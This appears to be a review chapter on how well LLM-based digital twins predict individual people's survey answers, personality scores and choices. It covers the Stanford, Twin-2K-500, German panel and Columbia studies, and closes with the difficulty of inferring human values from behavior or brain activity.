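The GPT-4o interview twins chose the same General Social Survey (GSS) answer as their person 65.7 percent of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.83. Park and colleagues gave other twins survey answers, leaving out the question to be predicted, or both interviews and survey answers. For comparison, they also made twins from basic demographics or a short self-description.

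| Information in the prompt | Normalized accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Normalized accuracy, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and surveys | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Surveys | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.74 | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Short self-description | 0.71 | 59.7% | 0.76 |

The newest analysis puts the GPT-4o demographic twins at 0.71 instead of 0.74, which makes the benefit of the interviews slightly larger.

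Many accounts of this study still cite its original figure of 85 percent, which was for interviews alone and so corresponds to the 0.83 in the table, not the 0.86. Park and colleagues first planned to score all 177 suitable GSS questions. They later removed 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, because a twin could copy the answer. In the Opus 5.5 analysis, restoring these questions raises the interview twins' accuracy from 69.4 to 72.4 percent, so their removal probably explains most of the drop from 0.85 to 0.83.

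### How the interviews help

Even without the duplicates, the transcripts contain some of the answers. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants. On average, participants had directly stated their answers to about 10 percent of the remaining GSS questions and had at least implied them for 41 percent. Coverage was 70 percent for facts and behavior but 24 percent for social and moral attitudes. Interview twins still beat demographic twins by about five percentage points on questions whose answers participants had neither stated nor clearly implied, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

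A much shorter interview might be almost as useful. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and about three-quarters of the gain over demographics remained. When they replaced the full transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 percent, so the participants' manner of speaking added very little to what they said as a predictor of their survey answers.

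Fine-tuning on many people's answers can also improve twins. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' answers. When prompted with their interviews and surveys, the model reached 75.2 percent on the GSS. It learned from fine-tuning how people's answers relate to their circumstances and other opinions, but the information about each individual still came from the prompt.

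### Personality and economic games

The study's results for personality and games call for more caution. With GPT-4o, the interview twins had a normalized correlation of 0.80 on the Big Five personality traits and 0.66 on the games. Park and colleagues calculated each correlation across one person's five traits or five games, then averaged over people. A twin can do well on this measure by reproducing the typical profile. The participants in *Twin-2K-500*, for example, averaged 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A twin that always rates agreeableness higher than neuroticism will match most people's profiles, even if it has no information about them.

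On the five-point personality scales, the GPT-4o interview twins were off by an average of 0.67 points, slightly worse than the 0.65 from predicting the sample average for everyone. With Opus 5.5, the error fell to 0.57 for interviews and 0.47 for interviews plus surveys, so the newer twins did learn something about individual personality. When people answered the same questions again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.30 points.

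The games showed no such improvement. With either model, the interview twins' error was about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for predicting the average choice. Adding surveys didn't help. This is unsurprising, because only about 5 percent of cases had even an indirect clue in the interviews to how someone would play. The games also put people's money at stake, and how generous people say they are may be a poor guide to what they do then.

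### Twin-2K-500

Researchers now commonly use *Twin-2K-500* for testing because its data is public. Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds in early 2025, paying them $37 each, or about $15 an hour. Participants answered 500 questions over the first three rounds. Of these, 412 were about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The other 88 came from well-known experiments on errors of judgment and a test of whether people would buy various products at given prices. The last round repeated the experiments and the pricing test.

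The researchers put each person's other answers in a prompt to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to predict their responses to the experiments and the pricing test. Binary questions were right or wrong, but other questions could earn partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of possible answers

If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was 71.72 percent and people's accuracy in repeating their own answers was 81.72 percent. The normalized accuracy is therefore

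71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

This looks better than the 0.83 for the Stanford interview twins, but partial credit makes a high score much easier to get. Random guessing was 59.17 percent accurate in *Twin-2K-500*, which gives it a normalized accuracy of 0.72. On the GSS, where only an exact match counts, random guessing was 35.2 percent accurate, for a normalized accuracy of 0.44. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance from random guessing to the retest each twin covers:

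*Twin-2K-500*: (71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) ≈ 0.56

GPT-4o interview twins: (65.7 − 35.2) / (79.5 − 35.2) ≈ 0.69

By this measure the Stanford twins did better, though the two sets of questions are very different. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't account for how most people answer.

Normalized accuracy can also be misleading at the top of the scale, since 1.0 isn't the maximum. Suppose a person has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer by mistake 10 percent of the time. If they are asked twice, their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that always gives the settled view will match 90 percent of the person's answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10. A twin at 1.0 could therefore still be missing something predictable about the person.

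Toubia and colleagues tried other methods, but none clearly beat the plain-text prompt. Summarizing each person's answers reduced accuracy to 68.0 percent, asking the model to reason gave 70.4 percent, and fine-tuning it on 500 examples gave 69.6 percent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins from this dataset in 19 further studies and found that twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

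Many of the worst predictions were for experiments in which people make choices that a careful reasoner would avoid. About 45 percent of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk, compared with 4 percent of twins. Even with hundreds of correct facts about a person, the model evidently gives the answer it would have given without them.

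### The German panel study

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of ways to build a twin from survey data. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984 and was not designed for this purpose. They took 500 people from the 2023 round and held back 183 questions for testing. Each twin received 38 basic facts about the person and up to 728 other answers. They tested 60 combinations of model, number of answers, format and whether the model reasoned before answering, which produced over two million predictions.

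They gave partial credit for near misses on scale and numeric questions, as Toubia and colleagues had. They also calculated the twin-human correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom on the same question. Giving everyone the typical answer can raise accuracy but not this correlation. With no personal data, one model was still 65 to 66 percent accurate, but its correlation was zero because all its twins were identical.

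Google's Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.59. Both models received all the answers as a question-and-answer dialog and reasoned before responding. The table shows how these two setups did with less data.

| Answers added to the basic facts | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 correlation | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
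| None | 74.8% | 0.36 | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| 182 | 70.5% | 0.34 | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| 364 | 75.5% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.47 |
| 546 | 77.2% | 0.54 | 75.3% | 0.57 |
| 728 | 78.8% | 0.50 | 76.7% | 0.59 |

Compared with the basic facts, the full set of answers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the correlation by 0.22 across all the combinations. Most of the improvement came from the second and third quarters of the data. The last quarter raised the average correlation by less than 0.01, so Kinzinger and Hartmann recommend stopping at three-quarters if data or computing is expensive.

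They had added the answers in order of how much people differed on each question. For a question with k possible answers, chosen by shares p₁ to p_k of the participants, the measure was

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

H is 1 if the answers are evenly spread and about 0.08 if 99 percent of people say yes and 1 percent say no. Choosing questions at random worked about as well, so the number of answers seems to matter more than this way of ranking them. The extra data helped most on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong.

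Switching from a written summary to the original questions and answers raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Mistral's Ministral 3 and 6.2 for Gemma 4, but by only 0.8 for Qwen 3. The questions and answers are almost three times as long as a summary, but they keep details that the summary loses. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six points for how annoyed she gets when others take her attention away, but her summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed. Reasoning improved the correlation for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, but it had little effect on accuracy and made predictions 3 to 21 times slower.

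The correlation of 0.59 is good evidence that these twins distinguish between people. It is weaker evidence that they capture anyone's character, because Kinzinger and Hartmann drew the test questions at random from the same survey as the prompts. Many of the questions are about migration, housing, work or income, and the prompt often still contains closely related facts. Only about 4 percent of the questions are about attitudes, values or personality.

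### Twins trained on personal writing

Survey answers reveal little about how a person talks or argues. An early attempt to capture this was a 2023 model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, experts on his work tried to pick his answer from a set of five, four of which came from the model. They succeeded 51 percent of the time, which is well above the 20 percent expected by chance but far from reliable. Dennett had published a huge amount on the kind of question the researchers asked, which is true of very few people.

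More recent projects use private messages, which most people have in large numbers. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes IMPersona, a test in which a model imitates someone in a chat with people who know them. Some topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, mainly test style, while others, such as which song puts the person in a good mood, require personal knowledge. Models fine-tuned on the person's messages fooled acquaintances more often than prompted models did, but sometimes had trouble keeping a conversation flowing.

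*Individual Turing Test* (Guo and Metaxas, 2026) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and memory systems on more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, while retrieval and memory were better at questions about opinions and preferences. This fits how the methods work, since every message shows the volunteer's style but only a few may show a particular preference. No method passed the test with judges who knew the volunteer, but the imitations did much better with strangers. Strangers can judge only whether a reply sounds like a plausible person, so testing with them provides little evidence of whether an imitation resembles the volunteer. Because the study had only one volunteer, it also can't show how much the results depend on the person.

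A good impression can fool even a person's acquaintances. *Who are you?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the machine with the person's friends, who also try to impersonate them. This gives a useful human standard, but it still measures how convincing an imitation is, and a friend can imitate someone convincingly without sharing their beliefs.

Other work tries to capture more than word choice. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on transcripts marked for the timing and rhythm of speech, which may reflect a speaker's cognitive state. Digital twins made by prompting a model tend to write in a recognizable style of their own. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), their texts varied less in length than people's and contained fewer names and other specific references, even when the prompts included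 detailed personal information.

Inferring someone's personality from their writing is harder than copying their style. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from that person's text. Most predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default. The average error was low because most people score near the average, but the predictions failed to identify people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only to a limited extent.

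### Commercial twins

Companies already sell simulated respondents for market research. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that one of them, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. Three of the Stanford study's authors cofounded Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made some revisions after it was founded. Stanford holds the interviews, and the participants' consent allows only academic use.

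Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that companies don't need to commission interviews, because loyalty programs and repeated customer surveys may already contain enough data. Using this data would make twins much cheaper but would remove the step at which people agree to be simulated. The Stanford participants knew that researchers would build models of how they might behave, and for 25 years they can ask for their data to be deleted. Someone who joined a loyalty program for the discounts may not know that a company has built a twin of them.

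## How closely LLM twins match their people

Many accuracy figures for LLM twins come from questions in the same surveys that supplied the twins' data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Between April and June 2025, they invited *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 further studies on subjects such as news sharing, hidden fees, online privacy, luxury goods and hiring, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, then put the same questions to each participant's twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's earlier answers.

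### The Columbia results

The researchers scored the answers by accuracy, with partial credit for near misses as in the original *Twin-2K-500* test, and by the twin-human correlation.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Twin-human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
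| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given a person's full data and twins given only demographics was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 achieved about 88 percent of the improvement over random answers without any information about the person.

The correlations show that the extra data helped. With full data, the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but the average was only 0.20. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in people's answers.

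Although their prompts were all alike, twins with no personal data reached 0.08 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and both the people and the model responded to the differences. This can inflate the results of individual studies. In one study, each person read two of 16 stories and predicted how positive or negative the next chapter would be. Their predictions correlated with their twins' at 0.55, but part of that correlation probably reflects differences between the stories rather than between the readers.

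The twins' average answers were also off, typically by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying only about ten people.

To find out whether the model or the data limited the twins' accuracy, they trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same personal data and real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the data. Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences apparently reveal little about how someone will rate a hotel fee. The twins did as well as the program did when trained on about 180 people, which is respectable given that the twins had no human answers to the new questions.

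Changing the language model made little difference. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. If their answers to a question on two occasions correlate at 0.6, a twin that always gave each person's settled view would still correlate with their answers on either occasion at √0.6, or about 0.77.

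### Why accuracy can look high

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. In one set of LLM twins, every twin answers 5. In another, each twin answers one point higher than its person.

| Person | Own answer | Twins that always answer 5 | Twins that are one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 7 |
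| **Accuracy** | | **0.87** | **0.83** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

The twins that always answer 5 contain no information about any individual, yet they have the higher accuracy. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, but researchers count it as 0.) These twins score well because most people answer near the middle and the formula divides each error by the full width of the scale. If someone answers 4, even a random answer is only 1.7 points away on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.71.

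Replacing demographics with full personal data had a similar effect on predictions of how little control participants felt they had. The correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The fuller twins were much better at identifying who felt less in control than others but hardly better at predicting each person's rating, and a twin meant to stand in for one person has to do both.

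### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's.

Twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. For example, people and twins rated the fairness of hidden fees almost identically on average (3.28 and 3.27 out of 7), but the standard deviation was 1.24 for people and 0.62 for twins. Across all outcomes, twins with full data gave answers closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.

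**Stereotyping.** The twins exaggerated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' support for government regulation of prices and fees. Support fell by 0.44 points among people and 0.97 among twins with each step toward the conservative end of a five-point scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis of *Twin-2K-500*, in which a few profile variables predicted twins' answers better than they predicted people's. The paper argues that giving twins more personal information doesn't reduce this problem, at least as measured by accuracy.

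**Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may partly reflect the twins' lack of variety, since twins that cluster near the middle will be closest to people who are also there. Differences by gender were slight in the one study that examined them. The twins' average was statistically indistinguishable from people's on three of eight workplace preferences among women and two of eight among men.

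**Ideological bias.** Some participants read job advertisements in which an algorithm, rather than the hiring team, screened applicants. Algorithmic screening lowered people's ratings of the hiring policy's fairness by 0.30 points out of 7, but twins' ratings by only 0.04. In other studies, twins' answers were more favorable than people's to regulation and to paying taxes for health care. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' bias as both "pro-technology" and "pro-human". The bias didn't appear in every measure, since the algorithm made people and twins less willing to apply for the job by similar amounts.

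**Excessive rationality.** Twins picked the correct definition of a fee from four options 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people, even though the prompt instructed the model to allow for human limitations and biases.

Twins can also show a famous bias more strongly than people do. In a well-known experiment on organ donation, making donation the default had a strong effect on the twins but not on the participants. In a less familiar experiment about green energy, the default affected the participants but not the twins. The model had probably learned the expected organ donation result from its training text, which would explain why the twins showed that effect more strongly than the participants.

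Newer models have not reliably fixed this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests six models on 16 judgment experiments from the original *Twin-2K-500* data. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the human results, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

### Why other studies report better numbers

Some of the higher correlations in other studies, such as Park and colleagues' 0.80 for personality, are calculated across each person's answers rather than across people. Suppose one person rates three statements 7, 5 and 2, another rates them 6, 3 and 1, and a third rates them 5, 4 and 1. If every twin answers 6, 4 and 1, the correlation across statements is at least 0.97 for each person. But there is no correlation across people for any statement, because the twins all give the same answers.

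The gap also appears in real data. In the psychometric study, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while correlations across each person's answers were medium to large for the same twins. A high correlation across a person's answers is therefore weak evidence that the twin captures what distinguishes that person from others.

How closely a twin matches its person also depends on the questions asked. A prompt may contain facts that nearly settle the answer. For instance, someone who has said they own their home is unlikely to report paying rent. Such stable facts are also easier to predict than opinions a person forms on the spot, such as whether a story is creative or a fee is fair.

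This probably explains much of the German panel's correlation of 0.59, because Kinzinger and Hartmann's test questions came from the same survey as the prompts and were mostly about circumstances such as work, housing and migration. The type of correlation doesn't explain it, since they compared people on each question, as the Columbia team did.

The German panel's questions were easier to predict than those in the Columbia test, even without detailed personal data. Twins given only basic facts reached correlations of 0.30 and 0.36 in the two best setups, at least twice the 0.145 for twins given only demographics in the Columbia test. Part of this difference may come from the number of facts, since the German twins received 38 and the American twins 14.

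Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each question in the German panel reveals more about what makes a person different than the personality and reasoning tests in *Twin-2K-500* do. Their data partly supports this. In one setup, full personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over no personal data, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia test. However, details about someone's job and housing may mainly help predict other details of their job and housing, so the 0.59 is a poor guide to how well a twin would predict someone's opinions.

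The German study shows that at least one of the five distortions is avoidable. Averaged over the setups, answers from twins based on Qwen 3 varied almost exactly as much as people's. Answers from the Gemma 4 twins varied 12 percent less, and answers from the Ministral 3 twins varied slightly more.

### Personal details and individual choices

Twins are usually tested on surveys, but Binz and colleagues studied whether personal information helps a model predict how someone will behave in a psychology experiment. They put a short interview before each transcript in Psych-201, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available.

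The information made almost no difference. Its effect ranged from a slight loss (d = −0.02) to a slight gain (d = 0.02), much smaller than the average loss from post-training. The result also held in experiments on development, where researchers know that age affects behavior.

This is strong evidence that a brief profile helps little, but weaker evidence about twins built from long interviews, because the profiles contained far less information than a two-hour conversation. Each transcript also included the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have already provided most of what the model could have inferred from age or education.

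### Whether twins' test scores mean the same thing

Psychologists usually assume that a questionnaire score reflects an underlying trait, so before comparing two groups' scores, they check whether the questions relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* applies two such checks to people and their twins on the Big Five personality traits. The first is whether the same questions cluster together in both groups, for example whether those who say they are talkative also tend to say they are outgoing. The second, stricter check is whether each question is tied to its cluster equally strongly in both groups.

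Twins based on Gemma 4 passed the first check, reproducing the expected five clusters, with every kind of prompt, while those based on Qwen 3.5 Plus passed with only one. Gemma 4 passed even when the prompt contained the task and nothing about the person. The model must have learned from its training text which questions belong together, so reproducing the clusters is not evidence that a twin resembles a particular person.

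No group of twins passed the stricter check. More than half of the questions were tied to their trait with a different strength among twins than among people, and the tie was often stronger among twins. A real person might enjoy parties but hate speaking up in meetings, whereas a twin is more likely to be outgoing in every answer. A one-point difference between two twins' scores may therefore not mean the same as a one-point difference between two people's.

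In a second sample, people's own answers did not form five clean clusters, so twins whose answers did would have matched the theory better than they matched the people. Most of the twins reproduced part of the human pattern, but none reproduced all of it.

Relevant data helped the twins more than additional data did. When the prompt contained only the answers most closely related to the Big Five, the twins did almost as well as with all the data, and sometimes better. With demographics alone, they did much worse. This fits the comparison between the German and Columbia results, where twins also did best when their data was closely related to the question.

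### Later attempts to improve the match

Because *Twin-2K-500* is public, other researchers can test new methods on the same people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaces a person's full list of answers with a description of that person. Software learned to construct these descriptions for one task, predicting whether someone would buy a product at a given price. With a small OpenAI model, the share of correct predictions rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in another. People repeated 85 percent of their own answers, so the method closed about a fifth of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, and the descriptions may not help with other kinds of questions.

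A more general method leaves the twins as they are and corrects their answers afterward. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, start with a set of reference questions that both the people and their twins have answered, and a new question that only the twins have answered. They then use the twins to learn how answers to the reference questions predict the answer to the new one, and apply the same rule to the people:

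fit β so that t ≈ Tβ,  then predict p = Pβ

T and P are the twins' and the people's answers to the reference questions, t is the twins' answers to the new question, p is the prediction for the people, and β is the weight given to each reference question. Suppose twins that score higher on worry about money score lower on willingness to pay for fast delivery. Even if every twin scores lower on worry than its person, the person's real answer about money will help predict their answer about delivery, provided the relationship also holds among people.

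Fan and colleagues first tried this correction on 500 people's film ratings. The uncorrected twins' ratings of a new film had a correlation of 0.349 with the people's own ratings. Adding the people's ratings of other films to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.406, while using the same ratings in the correction raised it to 0.516. They then applied the method to 13 versions of the *Twin-2K-500* twins. Across the two datasets, the best correction improved the correlation by 11 to 417 percent. The largest percentage gain was a rise from only 0.058 to 0.299.

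Those tests used the original *Twin-2K-500* questions, so they don't show that the method would work as well on the 19 new studies. Simpler corrections have achieved less. In the psychometric study, adjusting the twins' average answer to each personality question made their trait averages more accurate but barely changed the correlation across people.

The success of *SYN-DIGITS* also indicates that the twins are good at capturing how answers to different questions tend to go together. The method uses them only to learn these patterns, and takes its information about each individual from that person's real answers. A twin therefore doesn't need to answer as its person would, and the twins together serve, in effect, as a model of people in general.

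## Why behavior and brain activity do not settle what someone values

Even if an LLM twin predicted all of a person's answers, we would not know which answers express what the person wants and which are mistakes. Many participants in the *Twin-2K-500* surveys refused a vaccine that was less dangerous than the flu it prevented. Some may have misjudged the odds, while others may care more about not causing their own death than about surviving, and the refusal is equally easy to predict in both cases.

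### Inferring goals from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Researchers often prefer IRL to plain imitation because a goal carries over to new situations better than a list of actions does, and a machine given the goal can pursue it more skillfully than the person did.

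To work backward from behavior, IRL needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. A common one is that they are noisily rational, so better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β is how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random. The probabilities depend only on the product βQ, so a person with values Q and reliability β behaves exactly like one with values −Q and reliability −β, who wants the opposite but tends to pick what they want least. IRL excludes the second person by assuming that β is positive.

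The assumption causes problems when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man keeps losing at chess to his granddaughter because he captures every piece he can. With a positive β, IRL will infer that he likes capturing or likes losing. But there are at least three possible explanations for his play, and the help he needs depends on which is correct.

| Explanation | Why he captures | Help he would want |
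|---|---|---|
| He wants to win and plays badly | He overrates captures | Advice on better moves |
| He wants to lose and plays well | He knows that reckless captures will let her win | Silence, so that she doesn't notice |
| He follows a habit with no goal | He always has | None |

All three explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games doesn't help. If an observer initially gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, Bayes' rule leaves those numbers unchanged after every game. Asking him may not help either, because a kind grandfather who was losing on purpose would say he was trying to win. Watching him play an old rival would help only if the observer assumes that he wants to beat the rival and that his skill is about the same against both opponents.

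### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't work here. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The behavior, or policy, is

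π = p(R)

To separate the problem from a lack of data, they assume that the observer already knows π completely and can predict what the person will do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function there is some planner that produces π. Three of the possible pairs are absurd but very simple:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every blunder was therefore intended.
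- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person is therefore always wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For any pair that reproduces the behavior, that program can be at most a few lines shorter than the shortest program for π. The three absurd pairs add very little to π, so their programs are close to the shortest possible.

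A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify their biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the result but don't prove it. Program length also depends somewhat on the programming language.

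Another part of the result doesn't depend on that argument. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and acts against what they want. Describing this second pair takes only two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably exclude it.

Goals can make behavior easier to describe. If someone takes the bus when their train is canceled, a description that includes their destination covers both trips. The shortest program for π may well contain something like a destination. But preferring short programs gives us no way to identify that part as the person's goal rather than part of a complicated habit.

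A wrong guess about what a person values could do serious harm. Without assumptions about the planner, the process that turns values into actions, any choices an assistant makes for the person could be at least half as bad as the worst possible, according to some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", such as ideas about what is reasonable to want, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Their result therefore doesn't rule out inferring values with the help of such assumptions, and they hope that a few will be enough.

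Later work treats the problem as a standard limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result when explaining that demonstrations generally can't identify rewards reliably. Asking people which of two outcomes they prefer doesn't avoid the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this also requires a model of how people form preferences. A poor model may lead to a poor estimate of the reward. They studied whether researchers could influence people to express their preferences in ways that better match the model's assumptions.

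### Looking inside the brain

Brain data might reveal what someone values when behavior does not, because two people can do the same thing for different reasons and through different mental processes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are so good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers.

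If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show what she values. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 percent. The other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below 50 percent. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that, and a brain has no labeled variables.

Mineault and colleagues propose three ways to infer the brain's reward function. The most direct uses dopamine neurons, which fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. In the standard theory, their signal is a prediction error:

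δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the reward the animal expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ slightly discounts the future. Rearranging gives the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose a mouse expects a reward of 0.6, then gets some juice and expects nothing more after that. If its dopamine signal is 0.4, the juice was worth 1.0. But if researchers wrongly think the mouse expected only 0.2, they will calculate a value of 0.6 from the same signal.

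Unlike behavior, a dopamine signal distinguishes better from worse. If the grandfather's dopamine rose at checkmate, that would favor the view that he wanted to lose. But he might have wanted to win, and the rise might reflect his delight at his granddaughter's smile. Treating dopamine as the measure of what someone values is also a normative assumption. A smoker's dopamine may respond strongly to a cigarette even though they sincerely want to quit.

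The second approach traces the wiring that feeds into dopamine neurons. Songbirds are the best example of how the brain can compute a learned reward. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song. As it practices, its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song sounds better than expected. Researchers have traced this signal back to cortical areas that help the bird learn the tutor's song. Mineault and colleagues suggest that human brains may compute other learned rewards, such as aesthetic preferences, similarly.

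The third approach combines IRL with brain recordings, which could compensate for some of IRL's weaknesses. Most studies have instead inferred rewards from behavior alone and only afterward compared them with brain activity. IRL also works mainly in problems with few possible situations, which severely limits its use in everyday life.

All three approaches have to deal with rewards that are much messier than a score in a game. An experimenter may give every mouse the same drop of water, but the reward is the brain's response to it. There are also many rewards, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Their strength depends on the state of the body, since water is very rewarding to a thirsty person and worthless to one who has had enough. They also change with age and social setting. A realistic reward function would therefore look more like

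r = Σᵢ wᵢ(b, t) rᵢ(s)

where each rᵢ is one kind of reward and its weight wᵢ depends on the state of the body, b, and the person's stage of life, t. A few sessions in a laboratory might estimate the weights for one afternoon.

Scientists know a fair amount about how the brain processes food rewards, but much less about the rewards that matter most for safety, such as those involved in social instincts, affection and parental care. Many human studies use simple gambling tasks, which reveal little about what people want from life. Mineault and colleagues still think the research is worth doing, particularly on more natural decisions.

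### Many models fit the same brain data

Mineault and colleagues also consider the less direct method of comparing the brain with artificial networks trained for different purposes. If networks trained to recognize objects matched the visual cortex best, for example, the cortex might be optimized for something similar. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks partly by how well a linear readout of their internal activity predicts recordings from the visual cortex.

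In 2024, Mineault and colleagues reported that scores on nine visual datasets had barely changed in six years. They suggested three possible reasons: the networks are too similar, the scores are too noisy, or the test can't be used to distinguish different goals. Language research provides evidence for the last explanation. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts.

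The plateau has persisted. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks matched neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as they improved at recognizing objects, up to about 70 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test, where they explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that matched the neurons less well. According to *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), as models grow, they continue to match behavior better even after their match to neurons levels off.

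By 2026, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* had found that prediction scores plateaued similarly for every type of recording, and that networks with very different designs and training goals reached similar scores. Training the networks further on brain data brought moderate gains that mostly hadn't leveled off, so the plateau isn't a permanent limit on prediction. But we can't learn what the brain is optimized for from a network trained to match recordings.

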